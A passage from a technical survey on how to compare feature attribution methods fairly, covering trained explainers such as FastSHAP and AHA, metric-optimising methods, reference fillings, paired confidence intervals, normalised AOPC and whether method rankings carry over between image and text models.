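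*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes another compromise. The classifier learns only from complete texts, so it never learns a code from masked ones. The masks are trained so that the selected words predict the label and the remaining words don't. This training again relies on how the classifier reacts to masked texts, which are unlike those it learned from.

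Training on random masks teaches the predictor to handle partial inputs, but this is hard to do well because there are so many combinations of features. Jethani and colleagues recommend replacing masked features with a value that never occurs in the data, but Senetaire and colleagues found on a synthetic benchmark that selections became much worse when the value was far from typical data. They got better results by replacing masked features with random, plausible values.

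Even a perfect predictor trained on random masks doesn't prevent all encoding. In the coin-flip example, it would correctly give the label a 70% chance of matching $a$, but the selector can still show $a$ only when $c = 1$, when the label matches it 90% of the time. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature in a simulation, it learned this pattern for at least 80% of inputs. Limited to one patch in the animal test, it did so for every image.

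Oosterhuis and colleagues found the same weakness by another method. With ten yes/no features, they calculated the lowest error any method could reach for a given number of visible features if its selection conveyed no extra information. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all had errors below this limit, which proves that their selections did convey extra information. TabNet, which combines selection and prediction in one network, predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten.

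SUWR reveals features step by step and bases each choice only on the values it has already revealed, so hidden values can't influence the selection. It has to make the first choice before seeing any values, with the same probabilities for every input, and it can be slow when there are many features. SUWR also trains its own predictor, so its guarantee applies to that predictor and not to a model already in use.

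## How can trained explainers and per-input methods be compared fairly?

Researchers often put explainers trained against a frozen model in the same table as per-input methods, because a frozen model can't learn a code with the explainer. But a trained explainer's results also depend on its training data, random seed, training length and objective, and any of these can change which method ranks first.

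### How close is the network to its target?

Some explainers learn to imitate a slower attribution method. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network to output Shapley values in one pass. Kernel SHAP solves a weighted regression for every input, and FastSHAP uses the same regression as a training loss over many inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_{\theta,i}(x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

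Here $v_x(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present, $\phi_{\theta,i}$ is the network's attribution for feature $i$, and the sets $S$ are sampled according to the Shapley weights. If the attributions are complete, a flexible enough network that minimises this loss returns exact Shapley values, so training doesn't require precomputed Shapley values.

Real networks do not reach the minimum, and the remaining distance from the target is called the *amortisation error*. On three tabular data sets, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model per input to get as close to the exact values as FastSHAP did in one pass. The most efficient sampling method needed 200 to 500.

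A small amortisation error doesn't make the target faithful. In the three-feature example, a network that returned (4, 2, 2) would have a squared error of 2 against the Shapley values, (4, 1, 1), but would predict the effect of removing a single feature better than they do. A comparison should therefore report the output's distance from the target and its faithfulness separately.

The target may also describe a different model from the one being explained. By default, FastSHAP computes $v_x(S)$ with a surrogate, a second network trained to imitate the original on masked inputs. Jethani and colleagues also ran Kernel SHAP with this surrogate on CIFAR-10 photos. They measured accuracy after removing the top-ranked regions (exclusion) or keeping only those regions (inclusion), and averaged it over all amounts removed or kept.

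| Method | Model behind the scores | Exclusion (lower is better) | Inclusion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | Surrogate | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Kernel SHAP | Surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Kernel SHAP | Original, filled with zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Switching to the surrogate improved Kernel SHAP on both measures, so part of FastSHAP's lead over ordinary Kernel SHAP comes from the surrogate rather than from training an explainer. With the surrogate, both methods estimate the same Shapley values, but each scores better on one of the two measures. Exact estimates would have scored the same, so at least one method's estimates must be substantially inaccurate. The network used to measure accuracy was trained in almost the same way as the surrogate, which probably favours both methods that use the surrogate.

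### Finding and repairing poor outputs

A low average error can hide bad explanations of individual inputs. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, show a negative pizza review in which a trained explainer missed the words "not amazing", which the full Shapley computation had picked out. They propose two ways to detect such cases:

- Train the explainer several times with different random seeds (20 in their experiments) and measure how much the attributions for an input vary.
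- Train another network to predict the explainer's error, using sampled Shapley estimates as the reference.

The table shows the mean squared error against the compute-intensive Shapley values, for all inputs and for the half that scored as most reliable on these checks.

| Data | All inputs | Most reliable half |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News popularity | 0.032 | 0.025 |
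| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 |

For a doubtful input, the method computes a new sampled estimate and combines it with the network's output:

$$\phi = \lambda\,\phi_{\text{trained}} + (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{sampled}}$$

It chooses $\lambda$ on separate calibration data, with one value for each level of uncertainty. Combining the two estimates can give a lower error than either alone. If their errors are equally large and uncorrelated, averaging them halves the mean squared error. On two of the four data sets, the sampled estimates were worse than the trained explainer's, so replacing the explainer's output with them raised the error, while combining the two lowered it.

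Repairs also improved results on a removal test. On Yelp, repairing 60% of the explanations brought the accuracy curve close to that of the compute-intensive Shapley values for the top 30% of words. However, the checks only detect distance from Shapley values, and they can miss an error that all 20 networks share. A fair comparison also has to count the compute used for those networks and the repairs.

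### Training on deletion and insertion

Other explainers learn from the evaluation metric itself. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, introduce Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), which trains a network to lower deletion and raise insertion. Both metrics depend on sorting, which gives training nothing to follow, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the order as it was. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking:

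1. The explainer scores every pixel, and AHA averages the scores within each square of a grid.
2. AHA compares each square's score $a_i$ with the ideal score $p_j$ for each rank, using $-(a_i - p_j)^2$. It adds random noise, divides by a temperature and exponentiates, then rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1. Each square now holds a share of every rank.
3. Adding up the first $k$ ranks gives a soft mask that blends each square with the reference image.
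4. The frozen classifier scores the masked images, and gradients pass back through it to the explainer.

Suppose two squares score 0.9 and 0.6, and the ideal scores are 1 and 0.5. With a temperature of 1 and no noise, the first square is assigned a 54% share of first place. Raising its score slightly would raise that share slightly, so training can improve the ranking gradually.

Once trained, AHA explains an image in one pass, and it can refine the explanation by training for a few more steps on that image. The table shows results for ViT-B/16, a transformer that reads images as patches of 16 × 16 pixels, on 50,000 ImageNet validation photos. Each method explained the predicted class, and the scores are averages over black, grey and blurred references.

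| Method | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | Average drop, % (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, one pass | 0.473 | 15.9 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.527 | 12.5 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 11.2 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 48.7 | 13.645 |
| LeGrad | 0.400 | 20.4 | 0.006 |

TIS, MDA and LeGrad are per-input methods. TIS runs the classifier on subsets of patches, and LeGrad uses gradients of the attention weights. With a single pass, the trained explainer AHA scored worse than TIS, even on AHA's own training objective. It scored better than TIS after refinement, but refinement optimises the metric on the test image, so the refined version is partly a per-input method.

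*Average drop* multiplies the photo by its attribution, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and measures how far the classifier's score falls. AHA was not trained on this metric, and TIS did best on it. But the metric is a poor tie-breaker, because an attribution close to 1 almost everywhere would leave the photo nearly unchanged and get an almost perfect result. The result also depends on the model. On ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, refined AHA did better than TIS, with an average drop of 7.8 compared with 9.7.

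For more independent evidence, Schinagl and colleagues ran one-pass AHA on 5,000 photos that the classifier recognised with high confidence, using the settings of the MDA paper. They added the removal test ROAD and the metric MAS, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Higher values are better in every column.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | MAS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
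| AHA, one pass | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.555 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.543 |

AHA still led on ROAD, but only by 0.012 over TIS. ROAD also removes regions in ranked order, so it is fairly close to the training objective. MDA beat TIS on insertion minus deletion here but lost to it in the main comparison, which used different reference images and a broader set of photos.

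On ViT-B/32, AHA's maps also matched hand-drawn object outlines better than TIS's did (mean average precision 0.790 against 0.705). Schinagl and colleagues take this as a sign that the maps are not an artefact of the training objective. But the result is evidence of plausibility, and AHA's explainer is built on DINOv3, a separately trained image network that may be able to find objects regardless of what the classifier uses.

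An explainer trained on a metric could also learn pixel patterns that exploit weaknesses of the classifier. AHA guards against this by ranking squares instead of pixels, varying the size and position of the grid at random, and penalising isolated peaks. It scored 0.715 on insertion minus deletion with random grid sizes, and 0.671 to 0.710 with fixed ones. Randomising the grid size therefore did not lower the score, but the comparison can't show whether any such patterns remain.

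### Per-input methods can optimise the metric too

Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, ask why researchers use metrics to judge attributions but not to generate them. Their method, MDA, searches for the best order and size of the patch scores separately for each image, without training an explainer.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) does something similar for text. Its beam search builds a ranking word by word and keeps the most promising partial rankings at each step. Even when the search kept only one partial ranking, it beat LIME on a combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency and ran more than ten times as fast.

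*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on the outputs of existing attribution methods, after discarding any output that falls below a threshold on any of ten faithfulness metrics. Its training loss also rewards attributions that correlate with changes in the model's output. DeepFaith had the highest overall faithfulness on the same ten metrics, so every metric in the comparison had also influenced its training.

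Guo and colleagues also prove that one attribution can be optimal on all ten metrics, but the proof assumes that a single attribution fits every collection of removals as well as possible. No such attribution exists for the earlier model $3ab + 2cd$, where deletion and insertion favour different rankings.

Møller and colleagues train a network called Ra-NEM on the insertion and deletion curves. It differs from AHA mainly in its masks, which keep or replace each pixel completely.

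| Method | Trains an explainer? | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| TIS | No | No evaluation metric |
| MDA | No | Removal metrics, on each image |
| Beam search | No | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, on each text |
| FastSHAP | Yes | Match with Shapley values |
| DeepFaith | Yes | Correlation with output changes, on data filtered by ten metrics |
| AHA, Ra-NEM | Yes | Insertion and deletion |

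Methods should therefore not be divided by whether they train a network. MDA trains nothing, yet it has a direct advantage on removal metrics that FastSHAP, a trained explainer, lacks. To compare methods fairly, evaluators should state what each method optimised, including the reference values, and base their main conclusion on metrics that none of the methods optimised.

Changing only the filling may not be enough for a fair comparison, because the explainer may have trained on the new filling too. Ra-NEM outperformed RISE and Integrated Gradients on a ConvNeXt network with zeros, noise and blur, but it had trained on all three. Its lead over RISE was 0.199 with zeros and 0.063 with blur.

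### Is it legitimate to optimise the metric?

If a metric measures what the user wants, a method that scores better on it is a better method. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* concludes that anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality has "really no reason not to use" beam search. Møller and colleagues likewise call direct optimisation principled if faithfulness as measured by these curves is desirable. For example, someone who wants the smallest set of words that preserves a prediction should search for that set.

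The objection is that most users want to know how the model reached its prediction, and these metrics are only proxies for that. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) built EQO to test what happens when a proxy is the only goal. EQO adjusts a set of soft masks for each image to raise the insertion curve, without training an explainer. On ImageNet photos with a ResNet-50, it reached an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best established method. Its deletion score, 0.207, was the worst in the comparison.

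They then gave EQO completely black images and a target class. Its masks made convolutional networks predict that class in 92.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the network. The images contained no evidence for any class, so the masks must have created the patterns that the networks recognised.

In a further test, Zhang and McMillan found the internal channels that supported the original prediction for each photo, set them to zero and measured insertion again. EQO kept 82% of its score on the ResNet-50, while the established methods kept 38% to 46%. EQO's partial images therefore reached the right class largely through other channels. When they blocked changes that moved the network's activations away from their original values, the black-image effect almost disappeared and EQO's insertion score fell to 0.590, still above those of the established methods.

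The experiment shows that a very high insertion score can come from an exploit, and black images are an easy way to look for one. It isn't evidence against every method that optimises a metric, because EQO optimised insertion alone, with soft masks and without AHA's guards. The internal test also depends on setting channels to zero, which can put the network in unnatural states, and a related test on a vision transformer did not distinguish EQO from two established methods.

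A method that optimises deletion with one reference value may also score little better when deletion uses another. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested nine references on a vision transformer and found that deletion rankings depended too much on the reference to be reliable, while insertion was somewhat more stable.

When a method optimises a metric, a high score on that metric mainly shows that the optimiser works. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains attributions for language models, likewise states that its good result on a photo of a dog and a cat "merely validates that our algorithm transfers to Vision Transformers".

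### Data, seeds, tuning and new models

The explainer's training data must exclude the test images, or the explainer could memorise good attributions for them. Møller and colleagues took 10,000 training images from ImageNet's validation set and excluded the 1,000 they used for testing. AHA trained on ImageNet's training set, which the classifier had also trained on. This also keeps the test images separate, but classifiers are often more confident on images they have trained on, so the explainer may learn from unusually high scores.

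The random seed used in training can account for much of a trained explainer's lead over a per-input method. Ra-NEM's published score on insertion minus deletion for a ResNet-50 was 0.607, against 0.568 for RISE. Five further training runs with the same settings scored between 0.581 and 0.602. Using their average of 0.591 cuts the lead from 0.039 to 0.023. Testing on more images would not reveal this variation, because it comes from training.

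The ranking also depends on the training budget. Ra-NEM scored 0.520 after 252 seconds of training, behind RISE, and 0.617 after 967 seconds, ahead of it. Ra-NEM also did not win on every model. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, it came fifth with 0.395, while RISE scored 0.532.

Tuning should be equally thorough for both kinds of method. In the FastSHAP image experiments, the researchers explored several training settings for FastSHAP but ran Kernel SHAP and the gradient methods with their software's default settings. Any tuning should also use images that are not in the final test.

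A new model normally needs a new explainer. Schinagl and colleagues show why with a classifier they retrained on ImageNet after adding a small white circle to every training photo of sunglasses. The retrained classifier recognised all sunglasses photos that contained the circle. In the example they show, the explainer trained for the original classifier highlighted the usual features of the class and missed the circle, which emerged only over several refinement steps on the altered classifier. In one pass, AHA receives only the class to explain from the classifier, so its explanation cannot show that the classifier has changed. This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to find such shortcuts. A per-input method would use the altered classifier from the start.

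An explainer can still score well on a model it wasn't trained for. AHA trained for ViT-B/32 scored 0.650 on ViT-B/16, while the explainer trained for ViT-B/16 scored 0.715. MDA, which optimised its attributions on ViT-B/16 itself, scored 0.624. The two classifiers may rely on much the same parts of each photo, or the metric may mostly reward marking the object precisely. Either way, a high score is weak evidence that an explainer has learned anything specific to its model.

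### How many explanations repay the training?

If training costs $C$ and each explanation takes $t_{\text{trained}}$ with the explainer and $t_{\text{per-input}}$ without it, the two approaches cost the same after

$$N = \frac{C}{t_{\text{per-input}} - t_{\text{trained}}}$$

explanations. AHA took about 4.5 hours, or 16,200 seconds, to train for ViT-B/16. In one pass, it saves 1.167 − 0.016 = 1.151 seconds per image compared with TIS, so it breaks even after about 14,100 images. With three refinement steps the saving is only 0.62 seconds, and the number rises to about 26,100.

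Schinagl and colleagues report these figures as elapsed time. Training used four graphics processors (GPUs), while the explanation times come from one. Counting the time on every GPU multiplies the training time by four. The GPUs were not the same model, so the last column is only approximate.

| One-pass AHA compared with | Images to break even, elapsed time | Images to break even, GPU time |
|---|---|---|
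| MDA | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| TIS | 14,100 | 56,300 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68,900 | 275,700 |
| LeGrad | never | never |

For the 50,000 photos in the main test, training and running AHA would take 4.7 hours, against 16.2 hours for TIS. TIS would use slightly less GPU time, at 16.2 hours against 18.2. LeGrad is faster than AHA for any number of images, because it takes less time per image and needs no training.

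Other explainers need more or fewer images than this before training them saves time overall, depending mostly on the method they are compared with. On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train, and Kernel SHAP took 454 minutes to explain 1,000 images, so FastSHAP saves time after about 1,500 images. Compared with Grad-CAM, it would need about two million. Ra-NEM trained in under 12 minutes for a ResNet-50 and saves time over RISE after 76 images.

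Running time in seconds also depends on hardware and software. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) instead counts runs of the model, including those another method uses to produce a starting attribution. It excludes gradient methods from this count because a backward pass is not equivalent to a forward pass.

$C$ should also include the time spent on tuning and failed training runs, and replacing the classifier adds all of $C$ again. A team that updates its classifier every month and needs 10,000 explanations a month would never save enough time by using AHA instead of TIS to make up for AHA's training time, even by the more favourable count.

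## How should a comparison be run, and does its ranking carry over to other models?

A ranking depends on many choices besides the attribution methods. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven methods on one fixed model, a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. On their 116 test scans, altering a single choice often changed which method ranked first. The model classified only 57% of the scans correctly, but this doesn't invalidate the test, because an attribution should reflect what the model does even when it is wrong.

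The steps below follow the order in which a researcher has to take them, with the MRI study as the running example.

### Before any method runs

Researchers should decide what question a comparison is meant to answer before they choose a metric. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of a faithfulness criterion is not "a neutral measurement decision", and the MRI results support this. The two best methods were Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which follows attention through the layers and weights it by gradients. They tied on deletion at 0.336, where lower is better, and Grad-CAM was ahead on insertion, with 0.637 against 0.621. But over the first 30% of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout had the better deletion score, 0.110 against 0.117. Those early removals matter most to a radiologist who looks only at the brightest region. Researchers who choose a measure after seeing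 these results can choose the winner, so they should record their choice beforehand.

If it isn't clear which metrics and fillings suit the data, Gevaert and colleagues recommend a pilot study that tries many of them on a few images, followed by a detailed comparison of a few promising methods. The pilot should use images that the main comparison leaves out. Otherwise, a method that scored well on the pilot images by chance would carry that advantage into the main comparison.

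The next choices are the model, the inputs and the class to explain. The class matters because some methods ignore it. Attention maps, for example, are the same whether the class is malignant or benign. Poolpol and colleagues therefore also tested versions of the gradient-based methods that average over all three classes.

| Method | Deletion, one class explained | Deletion, averaged over classes |
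|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Attention in the last layer | not applicable | 0.407 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM easily beats last-layer attention when it explains a single class, but loses when it is averaged so that it no longer targets one class. Part of its lead therefore seems to come from using class information. However, the averaged versions also use absolute gradients instead of the usual positive part, which may have hurt Grad-CAM for a separate reason.

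A comparison must also use the same feature units for every method. Sarpong and Commey warn that scores for pixels, image segments and words are not directly comparable. One solution is to convert every attribution to the same patches before removing any, as the MRI study did.

Treating every method alike can still favor some methods over others. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers after taking the absolute value of every score. This removes the difference between evidence for and against the predicted class, so even an exact attribution can get a low correlation.

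Tuning should be equally thorough for every method, as with trained explainers. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, tuned settings by looking at the maps so that no metric would influence the choice, but this favours settings whose maps look plausible.

### Random scores and simple controls

A removal score means little without a random order's score for comparison. For their 2023 image and text benchmark, *M4*, Li, Du and colleagues measured AOPC on a ResNet-50, as well as the gap between the curves for removing the least and the most important features first. Higher is better for both.

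| Attribution | AOPC | Gap between the two curves |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 |
| Random scores | 0.599 | 0.008 |

Grad-CAM's 0.628 is less impressive than it looks on its own, because random scores come within 0.03 of it. The second column separates the real methods from random scores much better and reverses the order of those methods.

A complicated method should also be compared with a copy of itself that has one component removed. Several recent variants of Integrated Gradients use an image generator to replace the black reference with noise matched to the image, and the straight path with a curved one. When such a variant beats the ordinary version, either change could be the reason. If the endpoints are fixed, changing the path can only move credit between features that interact. For example, in $4x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the straight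 path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) gives attributions of (4, 1, 1), while switching on $x_2$ before $x_3$ gives (4, 0, 2). Both add up to 6.

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, separated the two changes on three data sets and two classifiers:

- They straightened the paths but kept the endpoints. The attributions were as good or better.
- They shuffled the matched noise among the images. Deletion improved in every setting.
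- They dropped the generator and used plain Gaussian noise with a straight line. This matched or beat both generators they tested in all six combinations.

Their own method, which averages straight-line attributions over several random noise references, ranked first of 15 methods on seven of nine metrics. They compared it with averaging the same number of random paths from one reference, using the same amount of computation. If the amount of computation had differed, the result might have shown only that averaging helps.

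### Several reference values

The MRI study shows how misleading it can be to use only one way of filling in removed patches. Its black and white fillings are values ten standard deviations below and above the mean, outside the range of any test scan. Attention masking stops the transformer from using the removed patches instead of replacing them.

| Deletion (lower is better) | Black | Scan's minimum | White | Attention masking |
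|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, does slightly worse than random with black filling but much better than random with attention masking. The scores in the black column are all close to one third, the average a three-class model would get if it gave every altered scan the same output. Black filling apparently ruined the scans so quickly that the order of removal hardly mattered.

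Blücher and colleagues found the same warning sign in their least reliable setups. Poolpol and colleagues reasonably prefer attention masking, but it works only for models with attention, and a scan with missing patches may still differ from the scans the model was trained on. It is safer to report results for two or three fillings with which the real methods clearly beat random order than to rely on one.

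### Paired intervals

Grad-CAM leads Gradient Attention Rollout by 0.010 with white filling. Poolpol and colleagues give overlapping 95% intervals for the two methods, 0.314 to 0.350 and 0.327 to 0.357. The overlap doesn't settle whether Grad-CAM is better, because both methods were applied to the same scans. Most of each interval's width may come from some scans being harder than others, which affects both methods.

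A paired comparison subtracts the two scores on each input first. With $n$ inputs, an average difference $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of the differences $s_d$, the interval is

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t$ is about 1.96 for large samples and 3.18 for four inputs. Here are invented deletion scores for four scans:

| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Scan 4 | Mean | 95% interval |
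|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| Method B | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.12 to 0.94 |
| B minus A | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.017 to 0.043 |

A is better on every scan and the paired interval excludes zero, even though the separate intervals overlap almost completely. If one patient supplies several scans, the differences should first be averaged within each patient, because scans of the same person are not independent. Methods that draw random samples need several runs per input. Comparing many pairs of methods requires a correction, because some differences will look real by chance.

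### Compute and settings

Nishankar and colleagues report the average time per explanation: 27 milliseconds for Grad-CAM, 480 for Integrated Gradients, 1,488 for LIME and 11,011 for occlusion. They also report 21 milliseconds for SmoothGrad and 32 for the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages several gradients, so it can't need less computation than one. The times must therefore partly reflect the software, which is a reason to count runs of the model as well. The metrics also take time to compute. In *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026), the faithfulness and stability metrics took the longest.

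Quantus, a software library of evaluation metrics, lets two teams run the same metric with the same settings, but those settings may not suit the data. For faithfulness correlation, Nishankar and colleagues used the default set size of 224 features, which is less than half a percent of a 224 × 224 image. They also cut the number of draws from the default 100 to 20. Every average was between −0.072 and 0.085, and they found no statistically significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Removing larger sets might have given a clearer signal, but they did not try it.

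Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for the write-up. It includes the score being explained, the feature units, any rescaling of the maps, the reference value, the sampling budget and seeds, and at least one metric each for faithfulness and stability.

### Why raw scores can't be compared between models

All of this concerns one model. Comparing removal scores from two models raises another problem, because the best attainable score depends on the model. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models whose four features all equal 1:

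- Model A: $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$
- Model B: $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$

Models A and B both have a score of 1, and the correct attributions are the coefficients. With the correct ranking, model A's score falls by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 in turn, for an average drop of 0.75. (This version of AOPC leaves out the zero at the start.) Model B's score falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, for an average drop of 0.90. Both rankings are perfect, so B's average drop is larger only because B relies mainly on one feature.

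The remedy is to find the highest and lowest AOPC that any ranking could reach on that model and input, and to rescale:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{lowest}}{\mathrm{highest} - \mathrm{lowest}}$$

(The formula printed in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest, which is evidently what the researchers intended.)

| Ranking | Raw AOPC | Lowest and highest possible | Normalised |
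|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, correct | 0.75 | 0.50 and 0.75 | 1 |
| Model B, correct | 0.90 | 0.35 and 0.90 | 1 |
| Model B, top two features swapped | 0.775 | 0.35 and 0.90 | 0.77 |

The gap of 0.15 between the correct rankings disappears. The result in the last row is worse than a missing correction, because a flawed ranking on B gets a higher raw score than a perfect one on A.

Interactions between features can shift the limits even further. Edin and colleagues compare a model in which either feature of a pair is enough with one in which both are necessary. Possible scores range from 0.325 to 0.6 for the first model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the second, so the worst ranking on the second model scores higher than the best ranking on the first.

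Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer ones, the researchers use beam search, which keeps $B$ partial orders at a time and takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model for $N$ words. A beam of 5 was enough for most of their data, and a text of 100 words took BERT about a minute. News articles needed a beam of 1,000. If the search misses the true maximum, a method can score above 1.

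On short restaurant and business reviews, the average upper limit was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a raw score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first but mediocre for the second. Edin and colleagues compared raw and normalised comprehensiveness for twelve language models and eight attribution methods. The rank correlation between the two versions was as low as 0.25 for rankings of models, but between 0.81 and 0.99 for rankings of methods on a single model.

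On a single input, normalising can't change the order of the methods, since it shifts and scales every score in the same way. The averages change slightly because inputs with a narrow range count for more. Researchers can therefore usually skip this step when comparing methods on one fixed model, but they need it when comparing models, even two training runs of the same architecture.

Normalising puts scores on a common scale but does not make the evidence behind them comparable. The ranking that does best on the removal test sets the upper limit, so a score of 1 still depends on how the model reacts to masked words.

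### Do rankings carry over?

The older benchmarks produced different results. M4 covered nine image models and five text models, and no method was consistently the most faithful, even within one model family. Grad-CAM had the best combined score on ResNet-50, while Integrated Gradients had the best on ResNet-101 and ResNet-152.

That reversal is weaker than it looks, because the combined score standardises five metrics within each model, which can magnify tiny gaps. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 1.000 and SmoothGrad 0.998 on one of the five metrics. Without that metric, SmoothGrad would have ranked first.

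Duan, Li and colleagues tested transfer more directly in their ECCV 2024 benchmark, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They ranked eight methods on six convolutional networks and four data sets, and called two rankings strongly related if their correlation exceeded 0.8.

| What changed | Strongly related rankings |
|---|---|
| The model, on the same data | 2 of 18 |
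| The data, with the same architecture | 5 of 18 |
| Most important first versus least important first | 0 of 9 |

ROAD, the test that uses a noisy average of neighbouring pixels, did no better, as none of its rankings in four test cases were strongly related. The threshold is strict, since with eight methods, a single one dropping four places is enough to miss it, but 2 of 18 is still a poor result. However, the rankings were nearly identical at epochs 100, 150 and 200 of a single training run, for a ResNet-18 trained on aerial photos.

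The LATEC benchmark, by Klein and colleagues, gave more optimistic results in the same year. It compared 17 methods using 20 metrics, and the rankings mostly held across data sets and architectures, except for layer-wise relevance propagation and the Grad-CAM family. The rankings did not hold across input types, such as photos, 3D scans and point clouds.

The two studies measured different things. LATEC looked at the overall pattern across many metrics, which smooths out noise. It also included LIME and Kernel SHAP, which ranked near the bottom on photos by most faithfulness metrics, and a few methods that always do badly make rankings look more alike. The averages also hide disagreement between metrics. On photos, occlusion ranked anywhere from 2nd to 16th depending on the faithfulness metric.

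Most of that evidence concerns convolutional networks. The 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covers one of these and seven newer designs, most of them transformers. For localisation, which tests whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object, method rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 between pairs of models (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48). Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, slightly below what a random pixel would score.

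Their rankings by the faithfulness estimate, which does remove pixels, carried over to other models no better. The ranking of eleven methods on ResNet-50 had correlations of −0.31 to 0.58 with the rankings on the other seven models. Many of the faithfulness scores are close to zero, so noise probably explains part of the disagreement. Stability also varied with the architecture.

A claim about models in general also needs enough models, because a thousand images explained on one network are still evidence about only that network. With eight models, two methods' average ranks must differ by at least 5.34 places out of eleven to be significantly different under the test that Nishankar and colleagues used, and few comparisons can show a difference that large.

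### What to repeat when the model changes

Checking the ranking on a few hundred inputs is probably enough for a later checkpoint of the same training run, provided training had already settled. The evidence comes from convolutional networks, so this is worth confirming once for any other architecture.

If the architecture or training data changes, or the model is retrained, the whole comparison needs to be rerun, including the attributions, the random baseline, the check on the fillings and the paired intervals. Tuned settings need rechecking, and trained explainers normally need retraining. Comparing scores between the old and new models requires computing the upper and lower limits for both.

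The question, the inputs, the feature units and the code can stay as they are. The old ranking is still useful for deciding which methods to try first, but it shouldn't be used to rule any out.
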